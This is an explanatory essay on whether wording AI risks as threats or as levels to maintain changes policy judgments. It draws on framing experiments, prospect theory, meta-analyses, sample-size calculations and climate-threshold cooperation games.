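# Does describing AI risks as threats or as levels to maintain change policy judgments?

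## The two descriptions and what a fair comparison requires

Writers can describe the same risk from artificial intelligence (AI) as a threat or as a level to maintain. A threat description names a bad event or process to prevent, as in "AI will erode public trust." A level description names a quantity to keep at or above some value, as in "Keep public trust at or above where it is now." Writers can also describe risks to human control over AI systems, paid work and the spread of political power in both ways.

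Whether the choice of description affects policy judgments is an empirical question. People who read one description might support different laws from people who read the other, find them more urgent, think the government should give them higher priority, or agree to spend more on them. The choice might also make no difference. Campaigners, officials and pollsters choose a wording each time they write about AI, and if the wording changes people's answers, polls on AI policy partly measure the effect of their own wording.

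### Where the contrast comes from

The explicit contrast comes from LongtermWiki, an experimental online reference work on AI and the long-term future. Language models generate all of its text, largely through Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, and a human editor directs the project. Any uncited percentage or grade in it may be a model-generated guess.

The wiki's page *AI Transition Model*, last edited in January 2026, presents a causal diagram in which root factors lead to scenarios, which lead to outcomes for humanity. The page contrasts "Trust erosion is a risk we must prevent" with "Trust is a parameter that AI affects in both directions", and "Concentration of power threatens democracy" with "Power distribution is a variable we can influence through policy".

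The page credits the parameter wording with four advantages:

- better modelling, because analysts can estimate current levels, trends and the effects of interventions;
- clearer priorities, because they can ask which parameters matter most for good outcomes;
- better allocation of resources, towards maintaining the critical parameters;
- tracking of progress, because they can check whether interventions improve the levels.

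No experiment or comparison backs any of the four, though they are reasonable things to hope for from a planning tool. The page recommends the approach to researchers, policymakers and forecasters, who might well plan better with a number in front of them. It offers no evidence on the separate question of whether a voter or legislator who reads the sentence about trust would back a different law.

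The wiki's own sentences would not make a good test either, because they differ in more than framing. *AI Transition Model* says many risks are simply falls in a parameter, so that "trust erosion" means trust declining. Two sentences that differed only in this way would state the same fact. But "must prevent" calls for action, while "affects in both directions" does not, and it allows that AI might do some good. Neither sentence gives a minimum. The idea of maintaining a level appears elsewhere on the page, in the lines about resources and about interventions that "increase or stabilize parameters".

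### Same facts or different facts

A frame is the way someone presents a matter. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, sorted a confused literature by whether the two frames being compared give the reader the same information.

Equivalence framing describes the same fact in two ways, such as "5% unemployment" and "95% employment", or "3% fat" and "97% fat-free". A reader who judges the two descriptions differently is responding to the wording. It can be hard to establish that two wordings mean the same thing, though. In the mid-1970s, between 44% and 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, while only about 22% would "forbid" it. Druckman accepts such cases as equivalence framing only if the wordings are logically equivalent and the researcher has not in fact asked two different questions.

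Emphasis framing directs attention to different facts or aspects of one issue. People tend to support more government spending on the poor when they hear that it helps poor people get ahead, and to oppose it when they hear that it raises taxes. They can respond this way without being irrational, because higher taxes are a real consideration and only one group heard about them.

*Equivalence and emphasis frames* points out that most political issues involve some number that a writer can state in equivalent ways. This holds for only some AI risks. Pollsters can measure trust in election results, but human control over AI has no agreed unit, so describing it as a level to maintain will have to add information that the threat description leaves out. Researchers have also studied equivalence framing much less than emphasis framing. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman, in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and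 Policy Solutions*, cite a review of 372 political framing experiments published since 2000, of which only 10% involved equivalence framing.

### What counts as a policy judgment

Researchers usually study such questions with survey experiments, which randomly assign the text or question each respondent sees. As EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains, random assignment lets researchers attribute differences between the groups' answers to the texts, apart from some random noise.

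The questions researchers ask afterwards matter as much as the texts. Support is the easiest response to measure and probably the least demanding for respondents to give. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a typical item, which has respondents rate their agreement that "AI requires regulation" from 1 to 7. Someone can answer 7 and still rank AI below hospitals, see no urgency and be unwilling to pay anything for regulation. Studies therefore need separate questions about priority, urgency, funding and willingness to act, for instance by signing a petition.

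All of these differ from judgments about the problem itself. In *Polarization over the priority of political problems*, Lauderdale and Blumenau used a large survey experiment in the United Kingdom and the United States to separate how bad an outcome is for the person it affects, how severe the problem is for society, and how much priority it deserves. A wrongful arrest after a face-recognition error is terrible for the person arrested, but a respondent may still think such arrests are rare or doubt that government can fix the problem. A text can therefore make people angrier about AI without changing what they want done.

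### One risk in two texts

Take a case with invented numbers. Trust in election results stands at 60% of adults, and analysts expect it to fall to 50% within four years as AI-made fake videos spread. A campaigner might write the threat version:

> Fake videos made with AI will erode public trust in election results. The government should prevent this.

A planner might write the level version:

> Today 60% of adults trust election results. AI could raise or lower that share. The government should keep it at 60% or above.

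Both are fair descriptions of the same worry, and they differ in at least six respects.

| Feature | Threat version | Level version |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative wording | "erode", "prevent" | "trust", "keep" |
| Reference point (the state from which people count gains and losses) | whatever level of trust the reader has in mind | today's 60% |
| Measurable quantity | none | share of adults who trust the results |
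| Stated minimum | none | 60% |
| Named cause | fake videos made with AI | AI in general |
| Can AI also raise the level? | only harm appears | yes |

Suppose that 62% of those who read the threat version support a law requiring labels on AI-made political videos, compared with 54% of those who read the level version. (These figures are invented too.) The eight-point gap could have come from any row of the table, so it doesn't show that threats persuade better.

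The named cause is an obvious possible explanation for any difference in support for labels, because labels are a remedy for fake videos and only the threat version mentions fake videos. Readers of the level version might care just as much about trust and prefer paper ballots or public audits, which would also keep the share at 60%.

The difference in the last row could change policy judgments by itself. A reader of the threat version who somehow knew the forecast would expect a loss of ten points. A reader of the level version who takes "raise or lower" to mean that ten points up and ten points down are equally likely would expect no change on average (½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0), and so would have good reason to want less done.

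The numbers in the level version also matter because readers compare them with what they already believed. Someone who assumed that 80% of adults trust election results learns that things are already worse than they thought, while someone who guessed 40% is relieved. A stated minimum, like a temperature limit in climate policy, also determines what counts as failure. A one-point fall to 59% breaches a minimum of 60%, though few people would call it "erosion", while even a fall to 56% counts as a success if the minimum is 55%.

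Prospect theory, a psychological account of choice, holds that people weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, so the negative wording would favour the threat version. But effects can also offset each other. If a named cause added fourteen points to the threat version and a clear target added six to the level version, the result would be the same gap of eight. Two large, opposing effects could also produce a gap of zero.

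### Changing one thing at a time

A cleaner test gives everyone the same opening:

> Today 60% of adults trust election results. Analysts expect fake videos made with AI to lower that share to 50% within four years.

One group then reads "The government should prevent the share from falling below 60%." The other reads "The government should keep the share at 60% or above." Both sentences set the same condition, and the cause, forecast, quantity and minimum are identical. Only the wording of the goal changes, from negative to positive. Other pairs could isolate the other features, for example by deleting the cause from both texts or by adding to one of them that AI tools might also help to expose fakes. Some features cannot be fully separated, because a numerical minimum requires a quantity to measure.

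Even this pair does not convey exactly the same information, because readers infer things from a writer's choice of words. People tend to describe good performance in positive terms and bad performance in negative ones, so a reader may reasonably guess that someone who talks about "falling" expects a fall. Sahn and colleagues call this "information leakage". Including the forecast in both texts leaves less room for such guesses.

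Readers can infer much that a text doesn't say, as an experiment on a different subject shows. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) gave 3,080 Americans a story about a country developing nuclear weapons. They randomly varied whether the story called the country a democracy, then asked about ten other characteristics, including its region, wealth, religion and trade with the United States. In the basic version of the story, which mentioned none of these, the groups' average answers differed on all ten. Readers of the "democracy" text were more likely to picture a rich, mostly white and Christian country allied with the United States.

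Asking people to think of the case in the abstract did not help. Adding details to the story helped only with those details and closely related ones. A story in which something close to chance decided the outcome worked best. In it, an assassin shot the president of a fragile democracy, who either died, so that the army took over, or survived. This gave readers less reason to think that the two countries differed in other ways. It is hard to see how to build such a chance event into a choice between "prevent" and "keep".

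The check that Dafoe and colleagues recommend is easier to apply here. Researchers can ask both groups about things the wording should not affect, such as how many adults trusted election results ten years ago, or who they think wrote the text. If one group imagines a campaign organisation and the other a statistics office, some of the gap in their answers may be due to the imagined author.

Readers' assumptions about the author don't spoil the comparison for a ministry choosing a sentence for a leaflet, because the leaflet's readers will make the same assumptions. But a psychologist testing whether negative wording by itself changes people's judgments has to separate the effect of the wording from the effect of those assumptions.

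### The closest tests so far

The study that comes closest to varying only one feature is about topics other than AI. In January 2020, Sahn and colleagues surveyed 3,510 US adults from a nationally representative panel about hospital access, school completion, drinking water and plastic in fish. In half of the design, respondents read only about a problem. On hospital access, some read that 20% of Americans live too far from a hospital to get adequate emergency care, and others read that 80% live close enough. The remaining respondents also read about a policy that would either cut the 20% to 10% or raise the 80% to 90%.

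The wording of the problem affected some answers more than others. On scales from 1 to 7, the negative version raised anger by 0.67 points, seriousness by 0.48, worry by 0.47 and priority for government by 0.28. The effect size (d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers) was 0.36 for anger and 0.16 for priority. The small effect on priority came largely from the issue of plastic in fish, where it was 0.53 points. For drinking water it was 0.04, and only the fish result was clearly distinguishable from chance.

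The wording of the policy made no detectable difference to approval or to willingness to support a petition or volunteer. This result is most directly relevant to the choice between "prevent" and "keep", since both words state a policy's purpose. But the policy texts were long, and part of the key wording came at the very end, where, as Sahn and colleagues concede, readers' attention may have been flagging. All the policies also promised an improvement rather than keeping something at its current level despite an expected fall, which is the usual aim in a level description.

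One possible reason for the split is that people have more settled views on questions about government. Party identification correlated at 0.28 with judgments of priority, compared with an average of 0.20 for anger, worry and seriousness. The data are too limited to show whether this explanation is right.

Two searches of preprints, up to December 2026, found no experiment that directly compares the two descriptions for AI, though a journal article or a polling firm's unpublished test may exist. The closest result comes from *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which tested a different change of wording. The researchers edited published articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions with the same substance. One used human terms for the software, such as "how they think", and the other referred to "the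 mechanisms behind them". Participants in the United States answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages, and 815 passed the reading tests. The human terms made little or no difference to their views.

A fifth group, of 97 people, read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, and their views shifted substantially. Hou and colleagues included this group to check that a single reading session could change people's views. They did not edit the articles or write a calmer version with the same facts, so the shift cannot be attributed to alarming wording rather than alarming content. The questions also covered views of AI, such as whether humans may lose control of it and whether safety testing works, rather than support for particular laws or spending. Still, the contrast suggests that a threat description has a fair chance of changing readers' minds if it tells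 them about a danger they had not considered. There is much less evidence that only switching from "keep" to "prevent" would do so.

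## The disease problem and the size of gain and loss effects

"Prevent the share from falling below 60%" and "keep the share at 60% or above" express the same goal in negative and positive words. Psychologists have studied such pairs for more than forty years, mostly by comparing gain wording, which describes what people obtain or keep, with loss wording, which describes what they lose or forgo. The experiment that made the subject famous found a very large effect. Later reviews mostly report much smaller ones, and one likely reason is that the original experiment did not measure support for a policy.

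Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine an unusual disease that experts expected to kill 600 Americans. The government could adopt one of two programmes, and the students were to assume that the scientific estimates of the results were exact. One group read the results described as lives saved, and another read them described as deaths.

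| Wording | Certain programme | Chose it | Risky programme | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | "200 people will be saved" | 72% | one chance in three of saving all 600, two in three of saving nobody | 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | "400 people will die" | 22% | one chance in three that nobody dies, two in three that all 600 die | 78% |

The two certain programmes are identical, because if 200 of the 600 people survive, 400 die. The two risky programmes are also identical, and they too save 200 people on average (⅓ × 600). Yet the share choosing the certain programme dropped by 50 percentage points when the wording changed from lives saved to deaths. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

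The effect in the disease problem is about d = 1.2, using a standard conversion from percentages (the logarithm of the odds ratio, multiplied by √3/π). In Sahn and colleagues' survey, wording social problems negatively raised their priority for government by d = 0.16.

But the students had to pick one of two programmes. Nobody asked them whether the government should act, how urgent the matter was or what they would pay. The 50-point swing was in their willingness to gamble with lives, so it isn't evidence that talk of losses makes people want more policy.

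### Why the choices reverse

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome by its distance from a reference point. Their explanation relies mainly on two further assumptions. The first is diminishing sensitivity, which means that each extra unit matters less the further it lies from the reference point. The second is loss aversion, which means that losses weigh more than gains of the same size.

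Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on both. The value v of an outcome x is:

- v(x) = x^0.88 if x is a gain;
- v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 if x is a loss.

The exponent of 0.88 produces the diminishing sensitivity, and the factor of 2.25 produces the loss aversion. Both are medians from only 25 graduate students, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and certain sums of money. The values can show how the theory works, but they are unlikely to hold exactly for voters thinking about AI.

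A certain gain of $100 is worth 100^0.88 = 57.5. An even chance of gaining $200 or nothing is worth half of 200^0.88, or 53.0, so the certain gain is better. If both are losses, the certain loss is worth −2.25 × 57.5 = −129.5 and the gamble is worth −2.25 × 53.0 = −119.1, so the gamble is better. The second $100 gained or lost matters less than the first, so an even chance of winning $200 isn't worth giving up a certain $100, and losing $200 is less than twice as bad as losing $100.

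Loss aversion does not contribute to this reversal, because the factor of 2.25 multiplies both options in the second choice. Any other positive factor would leave the preference the same.

The disease problem works the same way with lives in place of dollars. Saving 200 people for certain is worth 105.9, compared with 92.8 for a one-in-three chance of saving 600. A certain 400 deaths is worth −438.5, compared with −417.7 for a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths. These margins look rather thin for a swing of 50 points, but in the theory, people also underweight moderate and high probabilities. With the 1992 estimates, a two-in-three chance of a loss counts as only 0.56. This raises the value of the risky programme to about −353 in the version about deaths, but barely changes it in the version about lives saved (93.6 instead of 92.8).

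Loss aversion appears when people weigh a gain against a loss. The typical student in the 1992 experiment wanted an equal chance of winning $202 before accepting an even chance of losing $100. Loss aversion can also matter when one reader counts a change as a gain and another counts it as a loss, as might happen with a change in public trust.

### Which level people count from

In the trust example, the share is 60% today, the forecast is 50%, and the policy would hold the share at 60%. In prospect theory, the policy's value is the value of ending at 60% minus the value of ending at 50%. That difference depends on the level from which the reader measures gains and losses.

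| Level the reader counts from | Value of ending at 50% | Value of ending at 60% | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, a pessimist's idea of normal | 7.6 | 14.0 | 6.4 |
| 50%, the forecast | 0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 60%, today's level | −17.1 | 0 | 17.1 |
| 80%, an optimist's idea of normal | −44.9 | −31.4 | 13.5 |

The same ten points are worth 2.25 times as much to someone who counts from today's level as to someone who counts from the forecast. "Maintain 60%" can be read either way. A reader who thinks of 60% as normal will take it as a promise to avoid a ten-point loss, while one who has already accepted the forecast will take it as a promise of a ten-point gain.

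"Prevent a fall below 60%" can be read in the same two ways. If people count from 60% under both wordings, the policy is worth 17.1 either way, and prospect theory predicts no difference. It predicts a difference only if the wording moves the reference point. Perhaps "prevent a fall" draws attention to today's level and "keep" makes people think of the forecast, but the opposite is just as easy to imagine, and the theory has no rule for deciding which happens. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged in 1992 that no formal theory of framing exists. Their equations apply once a reader has settled on a way of seeing the choice.

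They observed that the reference point is usually a state people have got used to, but that social norms, expectations and aspirations can also set it. A label can change it too. When American politicians debated whether shops could pass on the cost of credit-card payments, the card industry asked them to call the price difference a cash discount rather than a surcharge. The two prices are the same either way, but "surcharge" makes the lower price the reference point. Card users then see paying more as a loss, which people object to more than missing a discount.

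The surcharge is a better model for AI policy than the disease problem because it involves deciding which of two states counts as normal, without a gamble. A threat description without numbers leaves readers to decide what is normal, while a level description suggests an answer. Researchers comparing the two descriptions therefore need to ask participants what share of adults they think normally trusts elections, and what share they would expect to do so if the government did nothing. Without those answers, researchers could make almost any result fit the theory afterwards.

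### Does "200" mean exactly 200?

Heilman and Miclea list four studies of the disease problem that did not reproduce Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 effect and others that found a smaller one. In many later studies, most people prefer the same programme under both wordings, but the deaths wording still moves some people towards the risky one. This weaker pattern has replicated well.

One of the failed replications was by the psychologist David Mandel, who has also objected to the problem itself. In ordinary conversation, "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be. Someone who reads it that way might expect 250 survivors, which is 50 more than the risky programme's average. The same person would read "400 people will die" as at least 400 and expect perhaps 450 deaths, which is 50 more than the risky programme's average. It would then be sensible to choose the certain option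 in the first version and the gamble in the second, because this reader expects the certain option to save more people in the first version than in the second.

Tversky and Kahneman told their students to treat the estimates as exact, but students filling in a brief classroom questionnaire may well have missed the word "exact". Stating both halves of the outcome is a better solution. If a text says that 200 people will be saved and 400 will not, the numbers add up to 600, so "200" cannot mean "at least 200".

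*Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* reports a large test of descriptions like these. The researchers wrote 18 descriptions of the options, nine in each frame. Each gave only the positive half of the outcome, only the negative half, or both. They combined the descriptions into all 81 possible pairs and tested them on an online sample of 906 people and a student sample of 521. The choice of description explained a good deal of the variation in people's willingness to take risks, which prospect theory doesn't predict. But a considerable framing effect remained when averaged over the balanced set of pairs, so missing halves explain only part of the famous result.

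Choices about money also favour the theory. "A sure gain of $240" is hard to read as "at least $240", and 84% of Tversky and Kahneman's students preferred it to a 25% chance of $1,000, even though the gamble was worth slightly more on average. When the choice was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000, 87% gambled. These results support the idea that people treat gains and losses differently, but they don't show that rewording can make people treat a gain as a loss, or the reverse, because the outcomes themselves differed.

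The ambiguity matters for AI texts too. "Keep the share at 60% or above" sets an explicit minimum, but "Trust will fall to 50%" gives no such bound, and a worried reader may take it to mean 50% or worse. Anyone comparing the two descriptions would do well to give both parts of every percentage, such as 60% who trust the results and 40% who don't.

### Risky choice, attribute and goal framing

Heilman and Miclea suspect that results conflict partly because researchers have treated framing as a single effect. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) had already divided it into three types in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, and descriptions of AI risks don't all belong to the same type.

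In risky choice framing, as in the disease problem, people choose between a certain and an uncertain option, and the wording changes how much risk they accept.

Attribute framing describes one characteristic of something in positive or negative terms, such as calling meat 75% lean or 25% fat. People usually judge the thing more favourably when the description is positive. *How Does Health-Related Advertising with a Regulatory Focus and Goal Framing* attributes this to the favourable associations that favourable words bring to mind. Dolgopolova, Li and colleagues pooled the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis and found that food attributes worded as gains had a larger effect on consumers' attitudes and intentions than those worded as losses.

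In goal framing, two messages recommend the same action. One describes the benefits of taking it and the other describes the harm of not taking it, and researchers look at which persuades more people.

The opening of a level description, "60% of adults trust election results", is the positive version of an attribute frame. The negative version would be "40% of adults do not trust election results". The negative version should make the present situation look worse, as it did in Sahn and colleagues' survey.

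The demand for action is closer to goal framing. A typical threat description amounts to "if the government does nothing, trust will fall", and a level description to "if the government acts, trust will stay where it is". A complete level description therefore usually combines a positive attribute with a positive goal, and the two could well have opposite effects. Saying that 60% of adults trust elections makes the problem look milder, which should lower its urgency. But "a law that keeps 60% of adults trusting elections" sounds pleasant and might win more approval than "a law against the erosion of trust". Studies that asked only about urgency and studies that asked only about approval could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which description works better.

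The two descriptions involve risky choice only when people have to choose between measures. In an invented example, a labelling law would certainly save five of the ten points of trust, while an untested detection system would have an even chance of saving all ten or none. The law is worth more when outcomes are counted as gains (4.1 against 3.8), but the system is worth more when they are counted as losses (−8.5 against −9.3). If a threat description leads people to count losses, it should make them more willing to bet on the untested system, even if they want action no more than other people do. Asking which measure people prefer might reveal this effect, but asking whether they support AI regulation in general would not.

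The word "prevent" may have an advantage of its own, because it suggests eliminating a danger. Prospect theory implies that people will pay more to cut a risk from 1% to zero than from 2% to 1%. Tversky and Kahneman describe an unpublished study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein of an imaginary vaccine that lowered the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine less when told it was effective in half of all cases than when told it was fully effective against one of two equally likely virus strains, although the protection was identical.

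A threat description can do the same for a policy. "Stop AI-made fake videos from eroding trust" offers complete protection against one cause. "Keep trust at 60%" reminds people that trust can fall for many other reasons, which makes it clearer that a law on fake videos is only a partial remedy. If the threat version won more support for such a law, this would be a plausible explanation that doesn't involve loss aversion.

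### What the meta-analyses found

Goal framing has the largest body of evidence, mostly from health campaigns. O'Keefe and Jensen (2009), in *The relative persuasiveness of gain-framed and loss-framed messages*, pooled 53 studies with 9,145 participants on messages that encouraged people to get checked for a disease. Loss wording was more persuasive, but only slightly (r = 0.04, or about d = 0.08). If half of all readers followed the advice, this would mean roughly 52% of those who read the loss message and 48% of those who read the gain message. In messages about preventing disease, the more obvious parallel to AI policy, the average difference is just as small but favours gain wording, largely because of messages about brushing and flossing.

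*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviews 1,149 studies of 30 message design choices, including whether to describe gains or losses, tell a story or give statistics, and depict a severe or a mild threat. For a typical choice, the average difference in persuasiveness between the two forms of a message was about r = 0.10, or d = 0.2.

To show how much results vary between studies, O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated 95% prediction intervals, which give the plausible range for the next single study rather than for the average, as a confidence interval does. These intervals typically included both negative and positive values, so a campaigner who picks the form that does better on average can still end up with the worse message for a particular topic and audience. The same was true under narrower conditions, such as a single type of behaviour.

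These figures measure the difference in effect between two messages, not how well either one works. If both were highly and similarly persuasive, the difference would be near zero. The figures are therefore compatible with the large shift in views that Hou and colleagues found among readers of articles on catastrophic AI dangers.

Environmental policy looks closer to AI than dental care does, but the evidence there is harder to use. *The effects of framing on environmental decisions* (Ropret Homar and Knežević Cvelbar, 2021) reviewed 47 studies. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) cites the review as showing that loss wording has more effect on what people report about themselves, including their attitudes. But according to the review's own abstract, gain wording has more effect on attitudes. Support for a policy is a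 kind of attitude, so the review gives no good reason to expect that a threat description would raise it.

Studies of political framing report larger effects. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments and found medium-sized effects of framing on political attitudes and emotions. A medium effect is conventionally a d of around 0.5, which is several times the difference between gain and loss messages about health. But most political experiments use emphasis framing, which can give people a reason to change their minds by bringing in a new consideration. Swapping "keep" for "prevent" in an otherwise identical text adds no new consideration.

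Two of Amsalem and Zoizner's other findings suggest that even the medium figure is probably too high for real politics. Effects on behaviour were negligible, and effects were small in experiments with competing frames, where people also meet the opposing side's description. Public argument about AI usually resembles the experiments with competing frames. A voter who hears from a campaign group that AI will erode trust in elections may hear from a technology company the same week that AI will help to expose fakes.

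The finding on behaviour seems to conflict with the health research. O'Keefe and Hoeken treat attitudes, intentions and behaviour as interchangeable when they compare two messages, because earlier work by O'Keefe found that the average gap was about the same for all three. The two claims may conflict less than they seem to. When the gap in attitudes is already close to zero, the gap in behaviour can't be much smaller. Political frames start from a larger effect on attitudes, and voting or volunteering takes more effort than answering a survey question.

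### How many people a test would need

Small effects need large samples. For two groups of equal size, the number of respondents required in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d².

The 1.96 comes from the usual two-sided 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power, meaning the study would detect a true effect of size d four times out of five. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

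| True effect (d) | Respondents per group | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 393 | 786 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 12,560 |

An ordinary opinion poll of 1,000 people, split in half, could detect the typical difference between two forms of a message (d = 0.2). Detecting the gap that O'Keefe and Jensen found between loss and gain wording (d = 0.08) would take about 2,450 people in each group. Testing whether the effect differs between groups such as Democrats and Republicans takes roughly four times the total sample if that difference is as large as the effect itself, even if the parties are equally represented.

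The rule also helps with interpreting studies that found no effect. About half of Sahn and colleagues' 3,510 respondents read about a policy. An even split between the two wordings gives about 880 people per group, enough to detect an effect of about d = 0.13 with 80% power. Using each person's answers on several issues would make somewhat smaller effects detectable. Their result for policy wording is good evidence against a medium-sized effect, but it can't rule out one as small as those in the health research.

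A study needs fewer people if it shows every respondent both versions, as Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2002) did with 102 people in two sessions a week apart. Because each person serves as their own comparison, the total number needed falls to 15.7 × (1 − r) / d², where r is the correlation between a person's two answers. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment, valuations of the same gamble in different sessions correlated at 0.55 on average. At that correlation, detecting d = 0.1 would take about 710 people instead of 3,140. But some people will remember the first version and try to give the same answer again, since most people, as Tversky and Kahneman observed, would like their preferences not to depend on the wording.

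## Climate limits and the wish to keep things as they are

Climate policy is the most developed case of a danger that governments also describe as a level. In the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, they agreed to stabilise greenhouse gases "at a level that would prevent dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". They did not settle on a figure until the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, when they chose a rise in global temperature of less than 2°C. A year later, in Cancún, they added that the limit might have to be 1.5°C, and the Paris Agreement mentions both figures.

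### Turning harm into a number

The global average temperature is used to represent the many harms of a warmer climate, from floods to failed harvests. *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) describes several uncertainties in using it to set a limit on emissions. Scientists know only a range for the warming that would "tip" critical parts of the Earth's system. They also don't know exactly how much warming a given concentration of carbon dioxide causes, or what concentration a given amount of emissions will produce.

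In 2009 Johan Rockström and other scientists proposed planetary boundaries, which are limits on environmental quantities such as carbon dioxide in the air. Evidence from the distant past suggested that the polar ice sheets had passed a tipping point somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and the scientists set their limit at 350, the safe end of that range. Less cautious people could have chosen 450 from the same evidence. The limit therefore includes a judgment about how much risk to accept, and readers who see only the number are likely to miss it.

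Readers may also assume that conditions suddenly get much worse once a limit is crossed. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, point out that science does not identify 2°C as the point where danger begins. Yet *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) describes 1.5°C as a threshold beyond which the effects could get worse rapidly. "Keep trust at 60% or above" might give the same impression, although nobody has shown that falling to 59% has any special effect.

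Climate limits set a maximum for something harmful, whereas the 60% in the trust example is a minimum for something good. So a writer can describe a danger as a level to maintain without switching to positive words, for instance by calling for the share of voters who believe fake videos to stay below 5%.

### A game with a known or an unknown limit

Barrett and Dannenberg, both economists, used games played for real money to study whether a limit makes people act. Ten students at a time played at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. Each started with €31, of which they could spend €11 on poker chips. The rules were:

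- each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1;
- every chip that anyone bought paid €0.05 to each of the ten players;
- in the versions with a threshold, every player lost €15 if the group bought too few chips.

Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips of their own, but neither the proposals nor the pledges were binding. The chips represented emissions cuts and the €15 represented a climate catastrophe, but the instructions did not mention the climate.

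Without a threshold, a cheap chip costs its buyer ten cents and returns only five to the buyer, though it returns fifty to the group in total. If everyone buys ten cheap chips, each player ends with €35, compared with €31 if nobody buys any. But each player would earn even more by buying none while the others still bought theirs.

A known threshold of 150 chips removes that temptation. If each player buys 15 chips, everyone ends with €32.50, and if nobody buys any, everyone ends with €16. If the others each buy 15, a player who buys 14 saves €1 but loses €15.05. Players who trust the others to buy their share therefore have a clear financial reason to do the same.

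In the third version, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. Each chip after the hundredth then lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to its buyer. With the usual €0.05, the chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer but costs €1. Players are therefore tempted again not to buy, and the group now stands to lose much more.

| | No threshold | Threshold of 150 | Threshold between 100 and 200 |
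|---|---|---|---|
| Average target that players proposed | 116 | 152 | 166 |
| Average number of chips a group bought | 49 | 151 | 77 |
| Players who bought at least what they had pledged | 33% | 98% | 18% |
| Groups that avoided the loss | no loss to avoid | 8 of 10 | none for certain; one had a 7% chance |

The players with the uncertain threshold proposed the highest targets but bought about half as many chips as those who knew the threshold. A researcher who asked only about targets would have concluded that uncertainty makes people more ambitious. Many of these players later said they had made their proposals or pledges to get others to contribute. Support for a strict AI safety goal may be just as poor a guide to how much people will pay to meet it.

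The results for the two versions with a threshold come from an experiment that Barrett and Dannenberg published in 2012. Uncertainty about where the threshold lay affected cooperation in that experiment, but uncertainty about the size of the loss did not.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then asked how much uncertainty about the threshold it takes for cooperation to fail. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range of w chips, one more chip within the range is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros to its buyer. A chip costs €1, so its value equals its price when w is about 15.8. Groups should therefore be able to cooperate when the range is narrower than that, and should fail when it is wider.

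| Range of the threshold | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss for certain | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results fit the prediction well. In the narrowest range, the six groups that fell short had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. Widening the range by five chips on each side reduced every group's chance to zero.

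Real negotiations last for years, and countries can watch what others do. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore used a ten-round game in which six players started with $40 each and lost 90% of what they had left if the group missed the threshold. When the threshold was $120, nine out of ten groups reached it. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, only three out of ten contributed $120 or more. The researchers ran the known-threshold groups last instead of assigning groups at random, but the result agrees with the earlier ones.

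Two more sets of groups began with the same wide range and received better information halfway through. Learning that the threshold was between $84 and $156 made little difference, but learning that it was between $108 and $132 clearly raised contributions in the second half. Seven of the ten groups given the narrower range reached $120, although with so few groups the difference between seven and three could be chance. Only two of the ten paid the $132 ($22 per player) that would have made them completely safe.

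### AI levels whose critical value nobody knows

It is unclear whether trust in election results has a critical value. Each lost point might do a little more harm than the last, as in the version of the game without a threshold. Or there might be a point at which the losing side stops accepting results. If, for illustration, this point were equally likely to lie anywhere between 30% and 60%, saving one point of trust within that range would lower the chance of a crisis by about three percentage points. If researchers narrowed the range to between 44% and 46%, saving one point within it would lower the chance by 50 percentage points.

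An AI company deciding how much to spend on detecting fake videos would have a much stronger reason to pay in the second case, if it expected other companies to pay too. In practice, nobody could even justify assuming that all values are equally likely, and players cooperate even less when they don't know the odds.

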